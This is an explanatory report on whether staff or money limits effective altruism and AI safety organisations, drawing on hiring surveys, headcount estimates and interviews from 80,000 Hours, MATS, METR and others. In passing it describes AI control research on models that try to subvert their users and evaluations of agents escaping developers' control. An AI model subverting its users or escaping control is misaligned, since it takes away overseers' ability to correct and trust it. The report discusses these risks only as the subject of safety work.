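# Recruiting staff for effective altruism and AI safety organisations, and why staff capacity limits them

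## What are these organisations, and what do their staff do?

A small set of nonprofits, foundations, university groups and company teams works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Together they employ perhaps a few thousand people. Many of them grew out of a movement called effective altruism or depend on its donors. Since about 2015, some of their leaders have said that suitable staff are harder to find than money, though others disagree.

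Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use their money and careers where they estimate these will do the most good. Its early projects were largely about giving. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that achieve the most with each dollar. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* how its interests then widened. Its staff started with world poverty, where they thought a person could have over 100 times the impact of someone working on social issues in a rich country. They moved on to factory farming, a problem that attracts far less money, and then to future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything. Considering future generations led them to existential risks, which are events that could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity.

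AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People in the field worry that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than itself, or that a small group could use such systems to seize power or make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls these the most pressing problems facing humanity, though it also reports how far experts disagree. When Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has called worries about extinction "preposterous".

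As the movement shifted from poverty to AI, finding people to do the work became a bigger obstacle for donors. A donor can provide more mosquito nets by paying a charity that already hands them out, but finding out whether a company could stop an AI system from working around its instructions requires people able to study the question, and ten years ago there were very few. Members of the movement had long debated whether to work on a cause directly or to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating from the salary. The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* explains that the better choice depends partly on whether the cause is shorter of people or of funds. In a 2015 article, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours urged readers to think more about gaps in talent and less about gaps in funding.

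Much of the recruiting that followed is called field-building, which means enlarging or improving a field by recruiting, training, funding or connecting people rather than by doing its research.

### The kinds of organisation

Research groups study AI systems and how to make them safe. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, meaning methods for getting useful work out of an AI system even if it is trying to subvert its users' intentions. Its researchers design experiments, run them on AI models and write up the results. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety teams, as do some universities.

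Model evaluators test what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It aims to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free access to their models.

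Policy institutes work on what governments and companies should do. GovAI, for example, publishes research on AI governance and writes analysis for particular decision-makers. It also trains people through a full-time fellowship, which draws nearly 20,000 applications and takes more than 100 people each year, according to *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), GovAI's advertisement for a one-year post for someone to start a new organisation.

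A grantmaker can be an institution that gives money away or a member of its staff who finds, investigates and recommends grants. The largest such institution in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving and posts as lukeprog, expected it to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants that year. The money funds proposals from outside, renewals for existing grantees, and active grantmaking, in which staff identify a missing project and recruit someone to start it.

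Donor advisers help other people decide where to give. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded one such organisation, Longview Philanthropy, in 2018. Its staff design giving strategies for wealthy donors, recommend grants for them to make, and run Longview's own funds.

Career advisers try to move people into the field. 80,000 Hours publishes guides to problems and careers and connects its readers with jobs. In 2025 it shifted most of its new effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Its reasons were that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that few people were working to reduce the risks (80,000 Hours, 2025).

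Training programmes prepare newcomers for research and other jobs. Most offer paid fellowships, in which newcomers work with a mentor, usually for three to six months. These often lead to a job. The best known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which supported several hundred scholars between 2021 and early 2026 (*How much technical talent is there?*, 2026). It is the largest such programme in the world, according to the episode notes for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution.

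The *Map of AI Safety v2*, from the website AISafety.com, divides the field more finely, into 16 categories of organisations and projects, including advocacy, forecasting, newsletters and podcasts. The categories overlap in practice, since GovAI, for example, does research, trains fellows and helps founders.

These organisations also employ people who aren't researchers. METR lists its employees under technical, operations and policy work. People in the field use "generalist" for someone who works in operations, programme management, field-building or similar areas. A generalist might run a fellowship or organise hiring.

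In hiring, a work test is a sample of the job's work that the applicant does and the employer grades. In a work trial, the candidate does the job for some days or weeks, with pay, before the employer decides whether to hire them. Many employers also look for mission alignment, which means that a candidate agrees with the organisation's purpose and its view of AI risk. The term is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems. Effective altruists care about the difference an action makes, so they often ask about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the hire, programme or grant. For example, if the runner-up would have done the job almost as well, choosing the best candidate made little difference.

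### Staff capacity and the two constraints

Staff capacity is the amount of work of acceptable quality that an organisation's present staff can do in a given time. A warehouse manager could estimate it fairly well from the hours on the rota, but hours are a poor guide in the organisations above because their work depends so much on judgement and knowledge of the field.

Grantmaking is the clearest example of this. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who posts as "cb" wrote in a comment on Muehlhauser's article that some renewals go through very quickly. In other cases, the grantmaker goes over the grantee's plans, pushes for more ambitious ones, helps make important hires and introduces the grantee to useful people. Someone new to AI safety could spend as many hours on the grant and do none of this, because they wouldn't know who the useful people are or which plans others have already tried.

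In active grantmaking, staff must decide what the field lacks, sketch an organisation that would supply it, and persuade a capable founder to start it. Muehlhauser estimates that this takes far more staff capacity per dollar than judging applications or renewing grants. Coefficient Giving closed one of its public requests for proposals to shift towards active grantmaking, although he would have preferred to have the staff for both. He was advertising jobs on his own team, so he had a reason to stress the staff shortage, but outsiders could see that the programme had closed.

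For the same reason, new staff do not add capacity immediately. They need context, and the colleagues who can provide it are usually the busiest. Muehlhauser has hired people straight out of university who soon did well, but he says a team can absorb only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Some jobs at an AI safety organisation, such as accounting, are easier to fill from outside because they do not require a view on how AI will develop.

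Whether more money would help an organisation depends on what limits it. The EA Forum entry illustrates the two main possibilities with two imaginary organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $5 million, enough to pay more staff | Under $1 million, just enough for current costs |
| Hiring | Has searched actively for a year and found nobody suitable | Has heard from several suitable people and cannot afford them |
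| Main constraint | Talent | Funding |

An organisation is talent-constrained if its main limit is a lack of suitable people, so that more money alone would add little. It is funding-constrained if suitable people go unhired because it lacks money. In practice, organisations fall somewhere between the two.

A shortage of talent can be hard to separate from a shortage of money. Vipul Naik suggested in 2014 that some organisations which complain of a talent shortage may pay too little, in which case their problem is partly one of funding. Other organisations have both money and promising applicants, but nobody with the time to train them. By 2020 Todd thought that the movement as a whole had a similar problem. According to the EA Forum entry, he believed the main bottlenecks were no longer talent or funding in general, but specific skills and "organizational capacity", including the management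 needed to train people.

### How many people work in the field?

Nobody keeps a register of people working on AI safety, and estimates of their number depend on who counts as a member of the field. The most widely quoted estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who put the field at 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, or part-time work adding up to it. By his count, technical research grew from about 300 FTEs to 600 over that period, and all other work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500.

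McAleese worked from lists of organisations. He searched for them on the web and with an AI research tool, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. His final figure for each was, by his own account, an intuitive guess. Some guesses were too low. He listed 10 technical staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there estimated about 18. Others were probably too high. He listed 25 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of the most advanced AI.

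His two totals imply growth of about 40% a year. Part of that growth is only apparent, since the later list includes organisations that the earlier one left out. His fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had employed its present number of people since the year it opened, which inflates the figures for the early years.

The grantmaker "cb" thinks the 2025 total is too low because it undercounts safety staff at AI companies and leaves out academics who do relevant work. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on Muehlhauser's article, had used McAleese's figures to project a total of about 1,400 people in May 2026, and "cb" expected that to be too low as well.

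There is some support for both complaints. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) criticised the leading companies for having so few safety staff that, by her rough estimate, they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is well above McAleese's figure of 105, which covers the first three companies but not xAI. Mentat complains that the column doesn't define "safety", so a broader definition may explain some of the gap.

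An automated classification of the papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the main academic machine-learning conferences, found 999 on AI safety. Of the 954 with retrievable full text, only about 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. A headcount that starts from a list of such organisations will miss many of the people who wrote the other papers, though many of them may work on safety only some of the time.

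80,000 Hours makes the same objection to the 1,100 figure and prefers "a few thousand". In January 2023 it estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the problem (90% confidence interval: 200 to 1,000), and another 800 or so in complementary roles. Todd told a reader of his newsletter he was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The field is small even by the higher figures. 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, just one of many environmental charities, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

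In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS worked on a fuller count, trying to find every organisation in the field and establish its headcount and yearly spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) give no totals but explain why counting is hard. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a careless count would include him four times. Counts also tend to miss contractors altogether. Some groups work only partly on AI, so someone has to decide what fraction of their staff to include. Non-Trivial, for example, supports young researchers across several causes and devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI.

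## Is it staff or money that limits them?

In 2015 most effective altruists thought about doing good mainly in terms of giving money. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (November 2015), Todd called this one of the movement's more serious mistakes. He traced it to the movement's origins, when GiveWell and similar groups found places where money would help because that was what they were looking for.

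By Todd's definition, a cause has a talent gap if adding a paid worker with a certain skill would create much more progress than donating the money to hire one. Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year. If a laboratory can quickly hire an equally good researcher with a $100,000 donation, there is no gap. If it would search for two years and find nobody, the researcher is worth far more to it than the donation. Todd accepted that enough money will usually produce the right person eventually, through very high pay or years of training, but in a cause with a talent gap, doing so is slow and expensive.

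One of Todd's examples was AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had recently raised large grants, and he doubted they could fill all their posts with talented researchers. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added only $1 million, because it judged that this would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to fund the work but thought too few people could do it. He didn't expect higher salaries to help much, since the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested.

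He expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. Open Philanthropy was giving tens of millions of dollars a year and planned to give hundreds of millions. He also expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in a couple of years, and he saw nothing that would increase the supply of workers as quickly. His forecast for these donors was probably too high. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 22 of them, who expected their giving to grow by 28% a year for five years, or a little more than threefold in total.

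Todd also gave arguments against his own view. Only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap, whereas anyone with money can help fill a funding gap. The effect of an extra worker is harder to measure than that of an extra batch of mosquito nets. Someone who wants to devote 30% of their resources to a cause can easily give 30% of their income, but few jobs take 30% of a working week. He thought these were good reasons for the movement to have started with money, but that it was now time to change. His employer advises people on careers, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

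### What leaders reported in 2017 and 2018

Todd had suggested measuring a shortage by asking leaders how they would trade donations against hires. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people from 17 organisations this way in August 2017. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a repeat of the survey with 37 people, about two-thirds of those invited. Most answered at a meeting of movement leaders in Oakland, California. Respondents rated how much talent and funding each constrained their organisation, from 0 to 4, and put a price on losing a recent hire.

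| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for talent constraint (0–4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average rating for funding constraint (0–4) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Median price of losing a senior hire | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Median price of losing a junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |

These figures come from the 2018 article. The 2017 article gives slightly different ratings for that year, 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding.

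The prices come from a hypothetical question. In 2018 each leader had to imagine that a typical recent hire could not work, for them or anyone else, for the next three years, and say how much money they would need today to make up for the loss. Of the 27 people who answered for a senior hire, nine wanted $10 million or more.

The answers varied widely. For senior hires in 2018, the 10th percentile was $380,000 and the 90th was $20 million, about fifty times as much. The median for a senior hire also tripled in a year, although 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar. With only about 25 answers each time, changing a few respondents could move the median a long way.

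The answers to another question in 2017 were more modest. Leaders estimated how much more good they would do over three years if their funding doubled, or if their pool of applicants doubled at the same quality. The 18 who answered gave averages of 36% for funding and 48% for applicants. When 80,000 Hours gave larger organisations more weight, the averages were 28% and 49%. By this measure, applicants limited the organisations more than funding did, especially the larger ones, but leaders thought they could do a good deal with extra money too.

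The sample limits conclusions about AI safety. In 2018, AI Impacts, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute each had only one respondent. Four respondents worked for Open Philanthropy, which had billions of dollars to give away and was unlikely to report a shortage of money. Three worked for 80,000 Hours itself.

### Why didn't they hire faster?

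Readers soon noticed that these organisations hired gradually and sometimes turned away people who looked qualified. This was odd, because if a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars beyond their salary, the organisations should have been hiring as fast as they could. 80000_Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, estimated that they had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people in total in the past year.

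The article's main answer was that the survey had asked about people who were already in the job. The employer has already found and trained them, and knows that they are good. A future hire still has to be found and trained, and might not work out. That work falls to senior staff, who could otherwise be making grants or meeting government officials. An organisation of fewer than 30 people can also absorb only a few newcomers a year, so it may care a great deal about whom it hires and still reject many reasonable applicants.

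80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a longer follow-up from May 2019, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose each new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. Candidate A would produce work worth $150,000 in that year, candidate B $110,000 and candidate C $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, A adds $50,000, B adds $10,000 and C adds nothing. A's output is 36% higher than B's, but A is worth five times as much to the organisation. A leader in this position could truthfully put a high price on A and see no reason to hire C.

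So slow hiring doesn't show that the leaders were wrong about the value of their staff, but it does make their valuations of past hires a poor guide for someone choosing a career, who would be a future hire. One commenter on the 2018 article argued that everything that makes hiring burdensome is also a reason to prefer earning to give, since a donor takes up none of a manager's time. The survey's author replied that the same burdens reduce the value of a donation if the organisation would spend it on hiring. Another reader doubted that organisations which could grow only slowly would spend extra donations on hiring. The author conceded that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake.

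The prices may also have been wrong even for past hires. Nobody had to pay them, and 80,000 Hours thought that most respondents had spent a couple of minutes thinking about their answers. Losing a good colleague is much easier to imagine than everything the organisation might do with $3 million, and leaders may overrate people they chose themselves. But some prices could have been too low, because leaders who want donations have a reason not to suggest that donations are worth little.

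A more basic problem is that such a price depends on the value of money as well as of the person. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants has little use for another million dollars, so its leader may ask for several million to part with an ordinary employee. In theory the leader should have considered passing the money on to a needier group, but 80,000 Hours suspected that many did not. If so, the figures were high partly because some organisations had plenty of money, which is a reason to donate elsewhere but little evidence of how good their staff were.

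Averages across all jobs also hid a difference between senior and junior jobs, a rough division made by a commenter on the 2018 article. The commenter thought organisations would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage operations without much help, but very few people could. Junior jobs had more talented candidates than places, because each recruit needed supervision and nobody can supervise dozens of people at once. The commenter imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement is short of talent, gives up a promising career, spends a long time applying without success and ends up worse off.

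*The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase. It said the phrase had led talented people, particularly recent graduates with little experience, to look for jobs they could not get, and that some had become disillusioned with the movement.

### 80,000 Hours drops the general term

80,000 Hours accepted much of this criticism in November 2018. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, it listed nine misconceptions about the term and took part of the blame for them. Its main correction was that a field usually lacks particular skills rather than "talent" in general. Work on AI, for example, was short of machine-learning researchers who understood the long-term risks, and of people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. Narrower requirements are harder to fill, so a talent gap can be a sign that most people, however able, would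 struggle to get the job.

The article also separates a shortage of money from a shortage of skilled people, which the surveys had placed side by side. An organisation can have both shortages or neither. Several respondents in 2018 had reported that neither was a serious limit. Their organisations may have been as large as they needed to be, or they may have lacked managers or a clear plan. Another commenter had already objected to using "funding-constrained" and "talent-constrained" as matching terms. The commenter argued that nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it had no use for more funds, yet people were calling organisations talent-constrained when they had no room for the talent that applied.

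80,000 Hours wrote that an organisation struggling to fill a job should seriously consider offering higher pay, but that this can cost far more than it seems to. Suppose an organisation has ten employees who each earn $100,000. If it offers $110,000 to attract an eleventh, and in fairness raises everyone else to the same level, the raises cost $100,000 a year and the new person effectively costs $210,000. Many candidates in this field also care about things other than money, so a large raise may attract few of them.

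80,000 Hours still thought that people who could fill one of the specific gaps should usually do that before considering earning to give. In April 2019 it added a warning to its 2015 article and both survey reports that they might mislead anyone who read them without the clarifications. In a follow-up a month later, it advised readers not to rely on the prices when choosing a career, and the writer thought there was "a good chance the figures are wrong".

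### How the balance moved with the money

Whether staff or money limits an organisation can change quickly when a large donor arrives or leaves. By 2021 Todd thought that the money committed to effective altruism had been growing faster than the number of people in it. One reason was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had chosen to earn to give and become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In February 2022 FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million that year and had AI among its priorities. For a while, people with a plausible project had a good chance of getting it funded.

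FTX went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A group that had planned its hiring around one of those grants could go from lacking people to lacking money within a week, even though its staff and applicants had not changed.

Two years after the collapse, leaders reported large needs for both staff and money. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* covers 25 people at a meeting for organisations that build and support the effective altruism movement. Respondents estimated how much more money their organisations could use in a year if a very large new funder covered extra spending until it became less than half as cost-effective as their present spending. The estimates totalled $86.25 million, with a median of $5 million per organisation. The cut-off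 is generous, and leaders have little reason to give a low figure when asked about a rich new donor. Even so, the estimates make it unlikely that these organisations already had all the money they could use.

The survey's questions about hiring were also better. Leaders now said how much money would make up for hiring their second choice, and how much for leaving the post empty.

| Average compensation needed | Junior post | Senior post |
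|---|---|---|
| To hire the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| To leave the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these figures, losing the favourite candidate costs an organisation only about a third as much as hiring nobody. The typical runner-up would therefore have done much of the good that the favourite did, which suggests that these organisations usually had more than one useful applicant. But a few very high answers raise the average value of the runners-up. The median value of a junior runner-up was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be no more than the cost of making the hire, so many organisations may have been right to hire only one person.

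The prices are much lower than those of 2017 and 2018, but that doesn't show the shortage eased. The earlier question was about an employee who could not do any work for three years, and it left out the possibility of a replacement. Respondents in 2024 had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some told Rethink Priorities that the questions were too difficult. The organisers had also chosen the guests partly for their work on communications and funding, so the results are weak evidence about AI research groups.

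By 2026 there was far more money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion for AI safety that year, but it was short of grantmakers.

### METR in 2026

METR, which evaluates AI models, has recently been looking for both money and staff. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) still asked for donations and estimated that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

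Business Insider visited METR's office in Berkeley the following summer. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the resulting story, puts METR's staff at 35. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said she would ideally make the team many times larger. She said METR could now raise the money it needed, but a shortage of people held it back. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited the questions they could study, particularly about how AI systems reason internally.

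Barnes was recruiting at the time, so she had a reason to advertise the shortage. But low salaries are unlikely to explain it. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement from March, offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year. At the top of that range, the $5 million METR had wanted for one line of work would pay about ten researchers for a year, before other costs.

Money may still be part of the problem. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies. But those companies also give their staff shares, which can become very valuable, and METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledged that METR has none to offer. A researcher who chooses an AI company over METR may therefore be taking the better financial offer, even if the salaries match. METR could try to make up the difference in cash, but it would then have to consider the pay of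 the new hire's 35 colleagues too. METR also refuses money from the leading AI companies and their employees, which protects its independence but rules out funding from some of the richest people who care about its work.

Some people do move for other reasons. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained leaving for METR by arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Painter thought that more company employees might follow if governments set clear rules for outside evaluation. Such moves help METR, but they add nobody to the field when the recruit already worked on safety, as Benton did at Anthropic.

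The length of a grant can matter as well as its size. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* points out that one-year grants are the norm in academia and philanthropy. A recent graduate may be happy with a short post and an uncertain future, but someone with a mortgage and children often isn't, and would want to know that the employer can pay them for at least two years. A group that receives $300,000 every year, but never knows whether the next grant will come, may fail to hire an experienced manager it could easily afford. To its director this looks like a shortage of managers, but a donor could solve it by promising the same money for longer.

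### Permission to hire

Some groups have the money and applicants to hire but can't, because they need someone else's approval. The best-known example is FHI, the Oxford institute whose unfilled posts Todd used in 2015 to illustrate a shortage of talent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centres to study the risks of advanced AI. It belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments.

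According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford's philosophy faculty barred it from hiring or raising funds starting in 2020, so it could not replace researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining researchers' contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. This is only FHI's side of its dispute with the university. But if its account of the freeze is right, neither donations nor good applicants could have helped it much in its last years, even though the movement around it had more money than ever before.

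A safety team inside a large company can face the same obstacle. Even if the company is rich and receives thousands of applications, the team cannot grow unless senior managers approve another post. Outsiders can easily mistake this for a shortage of researchers.

### A test for the binding limit

A donor or jobseeker can learn a lot about whether staff or money limits an organisation by asking what the next $200,000 would buy and what the next suitable applicant would add. A suitable applicant is someone who is good enough for the job and would accept the current salary.

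| The next $200,000 | The next suitable applicant | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would soon pay for useful work | Would add little, because there is no salary for them | Money |
| Would sit in the bank | Would soon do useful work | People with that skill |
| Would soon pay for useful work | Would soon do useful work | Both |
| Would sit in the bank | Would add little | Something else, such as managers' time or permission to hire |

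It is better to ask directors about specific events than for their opinions, since the surveys showed how unreliable quick estimates can be. A director who blames a lack of people should be able to say how long a post has been open and why the last few candidates didn't take it. If the director blames a lack of money, there should be a good candidate they can describe whom the organisation couldn't afford.

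Imagine an evaluator called Harbour, with 12 staff and enough money for 18 months. It has been looking for a senior researcher for eight months at a salary of $250,000. It made two offers, and both candidates chose AI companies instead. With another $200,000 a year it could offer 10% more, but giving its 12 existing staff the same $25,000 rise would cost $300,000. It could buy more computing time, but nobody is free to design the experiments. A suitable senior researcher could start next month on a study that Harbour has postponed twice. The only staff Harbour is short of are senior researchers. A bright graduate would add little at present, because the two researchers who could supervise a newcomer already supervise five people each.

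Larch, a hypothetical training programme, has six staff and enough money for five months. In the spring it advertised for a programme manager and found two people it would gladly have hired, but it could afford only one. The other still wants the job. $200,000 would pay the runner-up for well over a year and free the director from running admissions. Another suitable applicant wouldn't help, because Larch couldn't pay them either. Larch is limited by money, so a reader who wants to help it would do more by donating than by applying.

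If Larch belonged to a university that had frozen all new posts, it could not use the same $200,000 to hire the runner-up. A donor might then do better to pay a separate charity to employ the runner-up on Larch's behalf, if the university allowed it.

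## Which people are scarcest, and is AI changing that?

Organisations that struggle to hire usually lack people with particular skills, as 80,000 Hours concluded in 2018. To learn which skills, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, foundations and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. The interviews were mainly about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs are based on fewer conversations. Teichman presents the results as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many people held each view.

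### Too few people to supervise

Teichman's interviewees saw many talented junior researchers entering the field, but too few senior researchers who could supervise them. Organisations therefore hired only people who needed very little supervision. They wanted researchers who could choose a direction and contribute right away. Some larger organisations did have room for newcomers, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

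A shortage like this tends to sustain itself. Most researchers become senior by working under someone more experienced, so an employer that hires only experienced people does nothing to produce more of them. A small organisation also gains little from training a junior who leaves for an AI company just as they become useful.

MATS trains junior researchers, and it asked for donations in the same article. Its finding that there is a surplus of juniors is more credible because it was awkward for MATS to report. MATS had more to gain from its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring.

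BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, heard much the same when it spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Few people have five years' experience in AI safety, so employers looked for a strong record elsewhere. An engineer, for example, might have written reliable software at a demanding company and know how to help a junior colleague with a difficult bug.

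The article is short and undated, and each of its job profiles combines the wishes of several employers. It ends by recommending BlueDot's own course. It describes the employers as small organisations that can't match the salaries of big technology companies. That may explain part of their difficulty, but METR had similar trouble despite its high salaries.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

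MATS had asked similar questions in the winter and spring of 2024, when its staff conducted 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. In the resulting article, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. ("yams" is a forum username.)

An Iterator runs many experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next. A Connector has original ideas about how AI systems work or might fail and turns them into new lines of research. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes more by managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. These categories are loose, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

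| Type | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025, with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Highest at AI companies and at groups with fewer than 10 staff | Still strong, but interviewees expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Low | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Highest at groups with 10 to 30 staff | Rising, especially in policy |

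Demand for Connectors was low in 2024 because most small groups already had one in their founder, who had started the group to pursue a particular idea and wanted Iterators to test it. One interviewee complained that many of the "idea guys" in the field didn't have very good ideas. Amplifiers became important when a group reached about 20 people, too many for the founders to manage alone.

By late 2025, interviewees expected AI agents to run more experiments. If agents do, deciding what to investigate will become a larger part of a researcher's job, which favours Connectors. Companies still wanted Iterators, but Teichman told a reader that companies were now looking for Iterators with "extreme research taste". Research taste is the ability to identify promising questions, choose projects of a sensible size and decide what to do first without constant guidance.

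It is hard to know how much to trust these forecasts. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that interviewees' predictions about future needs "didn't consistently point in the same direction", although nearly every organisation expected to want more Amplifiers as it grew. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the study, still called Amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of field-building on the podcast Into AI Safety. When a reader asked Teichman how well the 2024 report had held up, he said that MATS hadn't formally checked. He thought the three types were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting. Some of the apparent shift could come from whom MATS interviewed, because the later interviews were fewer and covered more policy work.

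### How strong is the evidence for each role?

In late April 2026, Weronika Zurek collected every article and document about AI safety hiring that she could find from roughly the previous three years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) also draws on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and on conversations with people in the field. Zurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months, but she asked more experienced people to comment on the draft and usually marks where she is guessing.

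Zurek found the most support for a shortage of senior researchers. MATS, BlueDot and METR's founder all reported one. But their reports may overlap, because AI safety is a small field and MATS and BlueDot could have spoken to some of the same managers. Zurek also warns that her review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. None of these sources gives the number of vacant senior posts or how long they had been open.

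AI companies also need experienced software engineers who can build safety research into products, and fellowships rarely produce people that senior. Safety researchers test new ideas, and these engineers then add the successful ones to the company's models. For example, they must make a model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly choose engineers they already employ for this work.

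Research managers help researchers plan and finish their work. Zurek describes them as particularly hard to find, though a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. The 2024 MATS interviews offer some direct support for this, as groups with 10 to 30 staff said they wanted people to manage projects and researchers. Several wanted someone with strong views about research who was also willing to compromise. They had noticed that the two rarely went together, so they chose to hire for willingness to compromise, since their leaders could supply the views.

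There is less public evidence about heads of operations, who run an organisation's hiring, finances and internal systems. Zurek relies on her five interviews and other unpublished data, which readers cannot check. She plausibly suggests that organisations want someone both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in the cause. Leaving the post empty could seriously limit an organisation, because a good head of operations may allow it to take on several more researchers.

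Teichman's policy interviewees wanted people who had worked in government. They had met technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies existed or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn much of this only on the job, including when to raise an issue and how to work with opponents. Some posts also require a security clearance, a particular citizenship or a move to Washington or Brussels, which narrows the pool. But Zurek is less certain about policy than about any other area. The most thorough public article she found on policy hiring dates from 2023, and newer data pointing to a need for experienced political operators is unpublished.

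Zurek cites job listings, not just opinions, as evidence of demand for security specialists, who protect AI models and company systems from theft and attack. An analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board found that nearly half of the positions listed at AI companies called for information security skills. Respondents to a 2023 survey had also often named security experts as a group the field needed. The listings show that employers want these skills, but not that they fail to find them, and 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. Few programmes train people for this work. Zurek thinks that starting more would probably do a lot of good, but that the benefit depends on how AI models with strong security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos, change the work. She would like a good forecast of that.

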